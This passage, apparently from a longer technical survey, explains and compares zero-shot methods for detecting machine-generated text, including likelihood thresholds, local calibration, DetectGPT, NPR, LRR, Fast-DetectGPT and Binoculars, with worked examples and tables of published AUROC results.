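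The results for base models seem to conflict with the early detection experiments, in which GPT-2's text usually scored higher than human text. Different sampling methods probably explain much of the conflict. Gehrmann and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and top-k sampling, and OpenAI's test of a likelihood threshold also used top-k. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) show in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* that such settings can reverse which kind of text scores higher on average. They took 2,000 human texts from RAID, a collection covering many genres, and had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts from matching prompts with 37 different sampling settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The machine texts were more predictable than that at temperatures 0.7 (4.1) and 0.9 (11.1), but much less predictable at temperature 1 (38.1).

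Some of their other averages are erratic. Top-k sampling gave 6.4 with $k = 20$, 16.0 with $k = 50$ and 9.6 with $k = 75$, although a larger $k$ should make text less predictable. A few extremely improbable passages probably dominate some of these averages, so the smaller differences mean little.

Mitchell and colleagues, however, described their main method as plain sampling and found AUROCs of 0.82 and above for average log-likelihood. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the sampling was plain. Its method arranges all possible next tokens along a line from 0 to 1 in order of probability, giving each a segment as long as its probability. It then marks a random point in the segment of the token that actually appears in the text. If the scoring model generated the text by plain sampling, the marks spread evenly along the line, and if it used top-k,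 they thin out towards the improbable end. Using this method, Kempton and colleagues found that most of the leading papers on zero-shot detection, including DetectGPT, had used machine text affected by a software default. At the time, the Hugging Face library, which researchers commonly use to run language models, applied top-k sampling with $k = 50$ unless the user switched it off.

The inference that this default produced the high AUROCs fits the numbers, because plain samples from base models should have scored lower than human text, while truncated samples could easily have scored higher.

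The choice of human texts may also have mattered, as Ippolito and colleagues suspected in the case of GLTR. Cao and colleagues compared human and machine continuations of the same opening, whereas GLTR's human texts were unlike GPT-2's training data. Such texts have a higher log loss, which alone can turn a negative gap into a positive one. Length is a weaker explanation. Entropy rises less over a short excerpt, so machine text should be at less of a disadvantage there, but this alone would not make it score higher than human text.

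### Differences that averaging hides

A likelihood threshold should detect chatbot text more easily than plain samples from base models, because instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident. This advantage seems to be shrinking. In *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) used OPT-125M, a small open model, to score the first 200 tokens of texts written from RAID's prompts. Average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.85 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.63 on GPT-4. For three models current in early 2026, it was 0.56 (GPT-5.4), 0.51 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.63 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

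They attribute the decline to developers making their models less overconfident. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured the scores of finished texts and not the entropy of the models that wrote them. Whatever the cause, a teacher who relied on a threshold on raw likelihood would now do little better than guessing on text from these models.

Kempton and colleagues argue that much of the difference between human and machine text survives at the level of single tokens, and that averaging destroys it. At each position, the scoring model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden vector, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Similar vectors correspond to similar contexts. Kempton and colleagues divided the contexts in human and GPT-5.4 texts into 50 clusters and calculated the average log-likelihood of human and machine tokens in each.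 Over all clusters, the averages were −3.22 for human text and −3.05 for GPT-5.4. These are five of the ten largest clusters:

| Tokens in the cluster | Share from GPT-5.4 | Human average | GPT-5.4 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,057 | 49% | −1.78 | −1.18 |
| 42,547 | 56% | −4.11 | −3.32 |
| 54,897 | 64% | −3.08 | −3.31 |
| 44,465 | 87% | −3.79 | −3.87 |
| 43,404 | 56% | −4.13 | −4.65 |

Likelihood differs much more between clusters than between human and machine tokens. GPT-5.4's tokens are clearly more probable than human ones in the first two clusters and less probable in the last three, so opposite signals cancel when the raw values are added up. GPT-5.4 also supplied 87% of the tokens in the fourth cluster, where every kind of text scores low, which lowers its overall average even if its tokens are not unusual for that context.

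Reweighting the published figures shows roughly how much the shares matter. Across the ten largest clusters together, human tokens average −2.62 and GPT-5.4 tokens −2.57, a gap of 0.05. If GPT-5.4's tokens kept their average in each cluster but fell into the clusters in the same proportions as the human tokens, they would average −2.32 and the gap would be 0.31, six times as large.

Statisticians call the extreme form of this effect Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, because the populations being compared contain the groups in different proportions. The two-topic example with an AUROC of 0.34 is a case among whole texts. Kempton and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any signal weakened by averaging over unlike groups. Their own figures fit the looser definition, since GPT-5.4's text still has a slightly higher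 average overall and the direction of the difference varies from cluster to cluster.

Their correction, which they call local calibration, changes what a token's score means before adding up the scores. Let $g_i$ be the log-likelihood of token $i$, and let $Z_i$ describe its context. In the experiments, $Z_i$ consisted of 25 numbers summarising the hidden vector and the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens. A small neural network learns from labelled human texts how $g_i$ is distributed in each kind of context, and another learns the same from texts by the model to be detected. Both use a bell curve with a mean and a spread that depend on $Z_i$. The score of the text is

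$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(g_i \mid Z_i, \text{human})}{P(g_i \mid Z_i, \text{machine})}$$

A positive term is evidence for a human writer and a negative one for the machine. A fairly probable token tends to count towards the machine in a context like the first cluster, but towards a human in a context like the last, where GPT-5.4 chooses less probable tokens than people do.

The formula simplifies the optimal rule for deciding between two hypotheses in two ways. It treats tokens as independent once their contexts are known, which Kempton and colleagues acknowledge is false. It also leaves out how often human and machine texts reach each context. A token in the fourth cluster is much more likely to come from GPT-5.4, but the score ignores this evidence because its purpose was to test how much information the likelihoods themselves contain.

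The table compares raw average log-likelihood with the corrected version. The last three rows come from a second collection, which pairs human reviews of machine-learning papers with reviews by older chatbots. The recall figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Source of the machine text | AUROC, raw | AUROC, corrected | Recall, raw | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 6% | 33% |
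| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.1% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 2% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, reviews | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.5% | 64% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, reviews | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, reviews | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.02% | 84% |

These are large improvements, and the correction raised AUROC in all 30 comparisons, across five scores and six sources of machine text. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, a score with an AUROC of 0.92 still missed two thirds of GPT-5.4's texts.

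The comparison with raw likelihood also overstates how much context contributes. The corrected detector was trained on labelled texts from the model it had to detect, while raw likelihood used no such examples, so some of the gain could come from the training alone. A better control is the detector that Kempton and colleagues built from DMAP. Its basic version learns from labelled texts how often human and machine tokens fall in each part of the interval from 0 to 1, and applies the same pattern in every context. This version had an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-5.4. Letting the pattern vary with context raised the AUROC to 0.94. Both versions used labelled examples, so most of this gain seems to come from treating contexts separately, although the second version also has a more flexible model.

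The correction helped even a score that already has a baseline. Fast-DetectGPT, a later method, subtracts the log-likelihood expected under the model at each position, and the correction raised a simplified version of it from 0.63 to 0.85 on GPT-5.4. Corrected raw likelihood still did better than corrected Fast-DetectGPT on all six sources, probably because the networks can estimate the expected value from the hidden vector and leading probabilities they receive. Subtracting it beforehand would then add little and might discard useful information.

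Local calibration means the detector is no longer zero-shot. The networks learned from about 2,000 English texts from each source, and someone must decide in advance which models to detect. When Kempton and colleagues pooled the three newer chatbots, the corrected DMAP detector had an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 23% at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 52 to 64% recall when detecting one known chatbot. DALD, which fine-tunes the scoring model, did better on the pooled texts, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 46%.

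New genres caused a similar loss. They trained the networks on seven of RAID's eight genres and tested them on the one left out. For corrected log-likelihood on GPT-5.4, AUROC fell from 0.96 on the familiar genres to 0.84 on the unfamiliar one, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 50% to 27%. Recall varied widely around that 27% average depending on the genre left out, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

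## Comparing a passage with rewrites of itself

A teacher who has an essay but no prompt or similar texts has no baseline for how predictable the essay should be. DetectGPT creates a baseline from the essay itself. It makes many versions with a few words changed, uses one language model to score how predictable the original and each version are, and flags the original as machine-generated if its score is clearly higher than the versions' average.

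### The hypothesis

The method grew out of an intuition that its lead developer, Eric Mitchell, explains in Stanford HAI's article *Human Writer or AI?* (2023). He says that even strong models slightly favor one wording of an idea over another for no good reason. A model's own text already contains the wordings to which it gives more probability, so a small change will usually lower the score. A person's wording isn't shaped by the model's biases, so Mitchell expected a small change to human text to raise the score about as often as it lowers it.

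Mitchell and colleagues turn this into a claim about a quantity they call the **perturbation discrepancy**. Let $p$ be the source model, $x$ a passage, and $q(\cdot\mid x)$ a procedure that produces rewrites $\tilde x$ with small changes and a similar meaning. The discrepancy is the passage's log-likelihood minus the mean log-likelihood of its rewrites:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log p(\tilde x)\right]$$

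The hypothesis is that $d(x)$ is large and positive, with high probability, for text that $p$ generated, and tends towards zero for human text. The paper's subtitle uses the term "probability curvature" because the paper interprets $d(x)$ as a measure of how sharply the log-probability curves around the passage.

The rewrites have to be natural text. Swapping in random words would make almost any passage less probable, whoever wrote it, so the drop in probability would differ less between human-written and machine-generated text.

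To test the hypothesis, Mitchell and colleagues had four models each continue the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles. They compared the machine texts with the real articles at equal length, using 100 rewrites of each text. The discrepancies were consistently higher for the machine texts, and Stanford HAI describes the two sets of values as bell curves that barely overlapped.

### The algorithm

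DetectGPT produces its rewrites with T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. For one passage, the procedure is:

1. Remove randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words until 15% of the words are missing.
2. Have T5 fill every gap, drawing its words at temperature 1.
3. Repeat both steps on the original passage until there are about 100 rewrites.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the passage and of each rewrite under the source model.
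5. Subtract the mean of the rewrites from the passage's log-likelihood, and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the rewrites.
6. Flag the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

Each rewrite removes 15% of the words in pairs, so a 200-word passage loses 15 pairs. The 15% follows the usual practice for training BERT. Pairs did best in a small trial that also included spans of five and ten words. The published code leaves at least one original word between any two gaps so that T5 always has some original text on either side.

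With $k$ rewrites $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_k$, the score is

$$z(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma},\qquad \tilde\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde x_j),\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\log p(\tilde x_j)-\tilde\mu\right)^2$$

(The algorithm as printed in the paper divides by the square root of $\tilde\sigma$. This looks like a slip, because the paper's text and the code both divide by the standard deviation.)

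Consider two passages that both have a log-likelihood of −300, with five invented rewrites each:

| Passage | Log-likelihoods of the rewrites | Mean | Discrepancy | Standard deviation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −318, −310, −325, −314, −323 | −318 | 18 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| B | −296, −305, −301, −294, −309 | −301 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.16 |

If the passages are equally long, a threshold on raw likelihood must classify them the same way. DetectGPT separates them easily because every rewrite of A is less probable than A, as the hypothesis predicts for machine text, while two rewrites of B are more probable than B and three are less probable.

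The division matters when some passages are more sensitive to rewriting than others. If the rewrites of A had ranged from −270 to −370 around the same mean, a drop of 18 would have been well within their ordinary variation. Normalising raised AUROC by about 0.02 in the original experiments. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured a similar gain of 0.017 when they retested DetectGPT.

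Although the formulas use the log-likelihood of the whole passage, Mitchell and colleagues use the average per token in their code. This keeps a rewrite from scoring lower just because T5 filled a gap with more tokens than it replaced. If the passage and its rewrites have the same number of tokens, averaging divides both the discrepancy and the standard deviation by that number, so the normalised score stays the same. If A and B have 150 tokens each, for example, their discrepancies per token are 0.12 and 0.007.

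### What the rewrites cancel

A rewrite keeps 85% of the passage's words in their original order. Tokens before the first changed word have the same probabilities in both texts, so they cancel exactly when one log-likelihood is subtracted from the other. Most later tokens are also unchanged and follow nearly the same words. A rare subject or an unusual style therefore lowers the log-likelihoods of the passage and its rewrites by similar amounts.

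Suppose passage A were about a more obscure subject, which lowered every score by 120. Its log-likelihood would be −420 and its rewrites would average −438. At 150 tokens, the passage's average log-likelihood per token would fall from −2.0 to −2.8, easily enough for a fixed threshold to misclassify a machine text as human. The discrepancy would still be 18 and the normalised score 2.9. In the example of two topics with different averages, someone had to know a text's topic to subtract the right number, whereas the rewrites give an estimate of that number without anyone identifying the topic.

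The cancellation is only approximate, because T5 may remove the words that made the passage improbable. Like the scoring model, T5 lacks the prompt, so it may well replace an unusual word that the prompt called for with a more common one. That raises the rewrite's score and reduces the discrepancy, which is a likely reason why DetectGPT, like raw likelihood, misclassified GPT-4's passage about the capybara astrophysicist as human writing.

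### Results in 2023

The main experiments used five base models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters: GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories that Reddit users had written from prompts. The model that wrote a text also scored it. In the published code, each machine text includes the 30 human tokens and is 150 to 200 tokens long in total. The code then pairs each machine text with a human one and cuts the longer of the two to match the shorter. Detection should be slightly harder because every machine text begins with human writing.

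The first three columns of figures give AUROCs averaged over the five models. The last two give DetectGPT's results for the smallest and largest.

| Texts | Average log-likelihood | Mean log-rank | DetectGPT | DetectGPT, GPT-2 | DetectGPT, GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Stories | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

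On news, raw likelihood wrongly scored the human text higher than the machine text in 17 of every 100 random pairs, while DetectGPT did so in only 3. The errors fell from 18 to 8 on Wikipedia text and from 5 to 3 on stories, where there was little room for improvement.

DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and text. The exception was GPT-NeoX's stories, on which it scored 0.93, the same as raw likelihood and slightly below mean log-rank at 0.95. DetectGPT also had more difficulty detecting larger models. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC fell by 0.20 between GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, the same drop as for raw likelihood.

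Mitchell and colleagues also tried two commercial models with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2, on 150 texts from each of three collections. Expert answers to biomedical questions replaced the Wikipedia paragraphs. DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for raw likelihood. The improvement was largest for Jurassic-2, where the AUROC for news articles rose from 0.61 to 0.84. DetectGPT did not improve on raw likelihood for GPT-3's stories, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.88.

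The better of OpenAI's two RoBERTa classifiers, both trained on millions of GPT-2 samples, averaged 0.82 on the same texts. It did better than DetectGPT on news but worse on biomedical answers. In a separate test on German news, the classifiers failed altogether, while DetectGPT, using a multilingual version of T5, did almost as well as it had in English. A school with essays in several languages would have had good reason to prefer DetectGPT if it knew which model its students were using and could obtain that model's probabilities. DetectGPT was less accurate when the scoring model was not the one that had written the text.

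### Other ways of sampling

Truncated sampling directly raises the likelihood of machine text, so it should improve detection by raw scores more than detection by DetectGPT, and the results are consistent with this. Each cell gives the AUROC of mean log-rank, the strongest rival method, then that of DetectGPT.

| Sampling | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, as reported | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
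| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

DetectGPT's lead on news shrank from 0.10 to 0.08 with top-k and 0.05 with top-p. On stories it disappeared.

The first row probably describes top-k sampling with $k = 50$, the software default that Kempton and colleagues identified, rather than plain sampling. The published code is consistent with this, since it turns on random sampling without switching off the default. The default would also explain why the first two rows are so close, because cutting the candidates from 50 words to 40 changes little, while cutting them from the whole vocabulary to 40 should have had a large effect. The figures for DetectGPT remain valid for lightly truncated text, but they are weaker evidence than they seem about text sampled from the full distribution.

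### How many rewrites, how long a passage, and what threshold

The mean over $k$ random rewrites differs by chance from the mean over unlimited rewrites. The typical error is $\tilde\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, or $1/\sqrt{k}$ on the normalised scale, which is 1 with one rewrite, 0.32 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred. Passages A and B have scores 2.7 apart, so even a few rewrites would usually put them in the right order, but many real pairs have much closer scores.

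Mitchell and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to about 100 rewrites and then levelled off. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DetectGPT's AUROC, averaged over six source models and the same three kinds of text, rose from 0.867 with 10 rewrites to 0.896 with 20, 0.914 with 50 and 0.921 with 100. More rewrites did not make up for a weaker rewriting model, as 100 rewrites from a smaller T5 gave worse results than 10 from the larger one.

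Longer passages give most detectors more evidence, but they don't reliably help DetectGPT. When Mitchell and colleagues sorted their texts into three groups by length, the trend depended on the collection and the source model, and some of the longest texts were harder to classify. They suspect that T5 fills gaps less reliably when it has more than about 20 to fill at once. With about one gap every 13 words, a passage reaches that number at around 270 words. Filling the gaps in several rounds might solve the problem.

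That explanation does not account for a decline that Bao and colleagues observed in much shorter texts. As they included more of each GPT-4 story, DetectGPT became more accurate up to 90 words and less accurate beyond that. At 90 words, T5 has only six or seven gaps to fill. They speculate that scoring a passage as one long chain of tokens does not carry over well from one length to another. Their own method, which judges each token in its original context, improved steadily with length on the same stories.

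A baseline should help most in setting the threshold, since a cut-off on raw log-likelihood that suits one topic can misclassify nearly everything on another. Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B both to write the machine texts and to score passages, and plotted the discrepancies for four collections of text. A threshold slightly below 0.1 separated human from machine texts reasonably well in all four. This value appears to be the discrepancy per token before division by the standard deviation, because their code computes it on that scale. Passage A, at 0.12, would fall just above the threshold, and passage B, at 0.007, far below it.

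This is direct evidence that comparing a passage with its rewrites removes much of the variation between domains, and it is the most important result for a teacher with a single essay. But it covers only one source model, which scored its own text, and Mitchell and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it. Bao and colleagues recommend the normalised score for comparisons across models and collections, because the spread of unnormalised scores varies among them. The threshold of 0.1 may therefore not suit another model.

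### Scores that use ranks

Mean log-rank did better than average log-likelihood in all 15 original comparisons, so Su and colleagues looked for ways to use ranks in a score with a baseline. They proposed two methods, one of which uses rewrites.

The **normalised perturbed log-rank**, or NPR, puts log-rank in the place of log-likelihood and a ratio in the place of a difference. Let $R(x)$ be the mean log-rank of a passage. Then

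$$\mathrm{NPR}(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(\tilde x_j)}{R(x)}$$

If a passage has a mean log-rank of 1.00 and its rewrites average 1.10, the NPR is 1.10. A value above 1 means that rewriting has made the words less expected, and a higher value suggests that a machine wrote the passage. Su and colleagues differ slightly from Mitchell and colleagues in expecting rewriting to worsen the ranks in human text too, though by less than in machine text. A detector can work on either premise because it needs only a gap between the scores of human and machine text, and the human score does not have to be zero.

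The **log-likelihood log-rank ratio**, or LRR, needs no rewrites. It divides the total surprise of a passage by the total of its log-ranks:

$$\mathrm{LRR}(x)=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r_i}$$

In the earlier four-token example, "Dogs bark loudly.", the log-probabilities add up to −9.21 and the log-ranks to 3.99, so the LRR is 2.31. If "softly" replaces "loudly", with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of, say, 100, the numerator grows by half, to 13.82, but the denominator nearly doubles, to 7.50, and the ratio falls to 1.84. Text made of highly ranked words therefore tends to have a high LRR, which Su and colleagues treat as the sign of machine-generated text.

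The ratio also contains a rough baseline. Where many continuations would fit, even a sensible word has a low probability and often a middling rank, so both totals rise together and dividing them cancels part of the effect. The ratio is undefined for perfectly greedy text, because every token has rank 1 and the denominator is zero.

Su and colleagues tested the scores on seven source models, adding OPT-13B and Llama-13B to the original five. They used 300 pairs of texts from each collection and 50 rewrites, and again each model scored its own text. These are the average AUROCs:

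| Score | Rewrites | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | none | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Mean log-rank | none | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| LRR | none | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DetectGPT | 50 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| NPR | 50 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

NPR's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than DetectGPT's on average. NPR is also more practical because it needs fewer rewrites. Over six of the models, it had the same AUROC with 10 rewrites as DetectGPT had with 50 (0.914). When Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original five models with 100 rewrites, NPR still scored slightly higher on Wikipedia text and stories, but not on news.

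LRR's success on Wikipedia text is more surprising, because it outperformed both methods that use rewrites. It did slightly worse than DetectGPT on the three smallest source models and better on the four largest. The difference was greatest for Llama-13B, where LRR scored 0.69 and DetectGPT scored 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Bao and colleagues also found that LRR outperformed DetectGPT on Wikipedia text, with scores of 0.94 and 0.92.

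Memorisation could be one cause, though neither paper tests it. Wikipedia is a common source of training text. If a model has memorised a human-written paragraph, almost any rewrite would score lower than the original, so the paragraph would show the large discrepancy that DetectGPT uses to identify machine-generated text. Larger models memorise more, which would fit the decline with model size.

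Temperature changes the order of the methods again. Su and colleagues varied it for four of the models and averaged over all three kinds of text:

| Temperature | Average log-likelihood | LRR | DetectGPT | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

At a temperature of 0.7 or below, the plain log-likelihood threshold was nearly perfect and clearly better than DetectGPT. Such text contains so many probable words that its log-likelihood is enough to identify it, at least when the scoring model also generated the text.

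DetectGPT's decline at 0.5 is harder to explain, since the model's preferred wordings should be even more prominent there. Repetition may be the cause. When a base model repeats itself, T5 can restore a missing phrase by copying it from the next repetition, and a rewrite identical to the original shows no drop in likelihood. NPR holds up better, perhaps because the original's mean log-rank is close to zero at low temperatures, so changing even a few words multiplies it.

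All these results come from base models that scored their own text. Tests in which a different model scored chatbot text have been less favourable. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.58 over text from six chat models, and only 0.20 on one version of ChatGPT, where it usually ranked human text as more machine-like. *DetectZoo* (2026), a collection of detectors for text, audio and images, gives similar results for the two rank scores, LRR and NPR. Both reached 0.80 on ChatGPT's text, but on GPT-4's text LRR had 0.68 and NPR had 0.65.

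LRR has also done poorly on more recent test collections. With Falcon-7B as the scoring model, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, found AUROCs of 0.48, 0.53 and 0.81 on three of them, compared with 0.43, 0.56 and 0.76 for raw likelihood. Dividing by log-rank therefore improved results on the first and third collections and made them slightly worse on the second, though neither score was useful on the first.

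### The cost of rewriting

With 100 rewrites, DetectGPT needs T5 to produce 100 new versions of a passage and the scoring model to process 101 texts. A likelihood threshold needs one. Let $t_p$ be the time to produce a rewrite and $t_m$ the time to score a text. Su and colleagues estimate the time for $k$ rewrites as

$$k\,t_p+(k+1)\,t_m$$

On Su and colleagues' hardware, generating a rewrite took 0.10 seconds, and scoring a text took 0.06 seconds with GPT-2 and 0.60 with GPT-NeoX. Fifty rewrites took about 8 seconds per passage with GPT-2 and 36 with GPT-NeoX, and a hundred took about 16 and 71. NPR takes as long as DetectGPT for the same number of rewrites, but with ten it takes under 2 seconds per passage with GPT-2. Su and colleagues list LRR as taking twice as long as a likelihood threshold because they compute probabilities and ranks separately. A single forward pass provides both,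 so a program that computed them together could avoid most of the extra time.

These times are tolerable for one essay but not for a large collection. Bao and colleagues needed about 22 hours on a powerful graphics processor to run DetectGPT, with 100 rewrites per text, on the news articles from five source models. Using commercial models also costs money. The GPT-3 experiment used up to 75 rewrites per text, and according to a comment in the code of Mitchell and colleagues, OpenAI's interface counted every scored token twice, so testing a 200-token passage with 75 rewrites would have used about 30,000 tokens. To save money, Mitchell and colleagues tested only 150 texts per collection on the commercial models instead of 500.

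Much of this work is repetitive, because the rewrites of a passage are mostly the same text. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (2023) fits a statistical model that uses this overlap to predict the scores of rewrites, so the language model does not have to score them all. The language model cannot easily reuse its work from one rewrite to the next because, as Bao and colleagues point out, changing even a few words alters the context of everything after them, and the model must recompute the probabilities of those later words.

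## Comparing a passage with the model's own expectations

DetectGPT produces a hundred rewrites of a passage to estimate the log-likelihood expected of similar text. The scoring model can provide a similar estimate without any rewrites, because its probabilities for the next token also determine that token's expected log-probability. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this expected value as its baseline.

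### Holding the passage fixed

Bao and colleagues expect a model to favour probable words because it has learned the habits of many writers rather than those of one person. If the difference between human and machine text lies in individual word choices, a detector should compare each token with the alternatives that could have appeared in its place.

Fast-DetectGPT therefore leaves the passage unchanged. At position $i$, the model reads the original tokens $x_{<i}$ and gives its probabilities for the next one. A token drawn at random from these probabilities would have a log-probability with the expected value and variance

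$$\mu_i=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i}),\qquad \sigma_i^2=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i^2$$

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary, and a single forward pass provides everything they require. The score, which Bao and colleagues call **conditional probability curvature**, is the observed log-likelihood minus its expected value, divided by the expected spread:

$$z(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}}$$

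Since $\mu_i$ is minus the entropy $H_i$, the numerator is the passage's log-likelihood plus its total entropy. The variances add because each imagined draw depends only on the original passage, not on the other draws. By default, Bao and colleagues approximated the mean and variance with 10,000 random draws. The exact formulas gave almost the same accuracy and ran about 10% faster.

Two positions with invented probabilities show what the subtraction does:

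| Options at the position | Token that came | Log-probability | Expected value | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 0.9 and 0.1 | the likelier | −0.105 | −0.325 | 0.22 |
| Two, at 0.9 and 0.1 | the rarer | −2.303 | −0.325 | −1.98 |
| Four, at 0.25 each | any | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |

Raw likelihood is much lower for a token chosen from the four equally likely options than for the likelier token in the two-option case, even though no other choice among the four would have scored higher. Subtracting the expected score at each position removes this penalty.

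Now take two passages of 100 tokens made up of such positions. A program that always picks the more likely word wrote the first, in which 50 positions have two options and 50 have four. A person wrote the second, in which 80 positions have two options and 20 have four. When there were two options, the person chose the more likely word nine times in ten, exactly as often as the model predicts.

| Writer | Average log-likelihood | Expected average | Score $z$ |
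|---|---|---|---|
| Program | −0.75 | −0.86 | 2.4 |
| Person | −0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |

A threshold on raw likelihood would flag the human-written passage before the machine-generated one, because the human's subject left fewer choices of wording. The centred score subtracts the expected value and ranks the two passages correctly, without any knowledge of their subjects.

Fast-DetectGPT is simple, but it ignores how changing one word affects the probabilities of the words after it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses invented probabilities to illustrate how large that effect can be. In its example, "rises" has a probability of 0.88 after "The sun also", because of Hemingway's title, but only 0.001 after "The sun is". A rewrite that changed "also" would probably make "rises" less likely too, and DetectGPT would count both changes. Fast-DetectGPT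 compares "also" with other possible third words, but it always scores "rises" as the word after the original "also". *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) accordingly describes Fast-DetectGPT's fixed-passage probability as a biased but efficient estimate of the one DetectGPT uses.

### Accuracy and speed with the source model

The bias did no visible harm when Bao and colleagues repeated the DetectGPT experiments with the same five base models and three kinds of text. The model that wrote a text also scored it. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the five models:

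| Texts | Average log-likelihood | Entropy | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.831 | 0.567 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Wikipedia | 0.828 | 0.564 | 0.919 | 0.987 |
| Stories | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| All three | 0.868 | 0.505 | 0.955 | 0.989 |

Out of 100 random pairs of one human and one machine text, DetectGPT ranked the human text as more likely to be machine-generated in between four and five pairs, and Fast-DetectGPT did so in about one.

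Entropy alone was no better than guessing, but adding it to the log-likelihood accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.868 to 0.989. Dividing by the spread contributed only 0.002. Entropy measures how much choice each context left the writer, and a low likelihood is hard to interpret without that information. In one experiment with news written by ChatGPT, adding the entropy reduced the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63, which cut their variance by 44%.

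Fast-DetectGPT's gains were largest where DetectGPT had struggled. On GPT-NeoX's Wikipedia text, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.96. On Llama-13B's, raw likelihood and DetectGPT were both close to chance, at 0.51 and 0.52, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.87. It also did well at low temperatures, where DetectGPT had fallen behind raw likelihood. At a temperature of 0.8, DetectGPT averaged 0.965, raw likelihood 0.978 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.9995. At 0.6, raw likelihood alone reached 0.997, so a baseline could add almost nothing.

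Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds to process the news articles that had taken DetectGPT 22 hours, making it about 340 times as fast.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

The model that supplies the expectations need not be the one that scores the passage. When Bao and colleagues drew the alternative tokens from GPT-J and scored them with the source model, the average AUROC over three source models rose slightly, from 0.9925 to 0.9945. The Binoculars score of Hans and colleagues always uses two related models, and it divides the observed value by the expected one. Let $p$ be the scoring model and $q$ its companion. The score is the ratio of the passage's log-perplexity, which is $-\ell(x)$, to what Hans and colleagues call its log cross-perplexity:

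$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator measures the surprisal of the actual tokens under the scoring model, and the denominator measures the average surprisal, under the same model, of tokens drawn from the companion. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two models in the denominator. The version here follows the paper's description in words and the models it used.) In the standard set-up, $p$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct and $q$ is its base model, Falcon-7B. The two models must share a vocabulary for the sum over $v$ to make sense.

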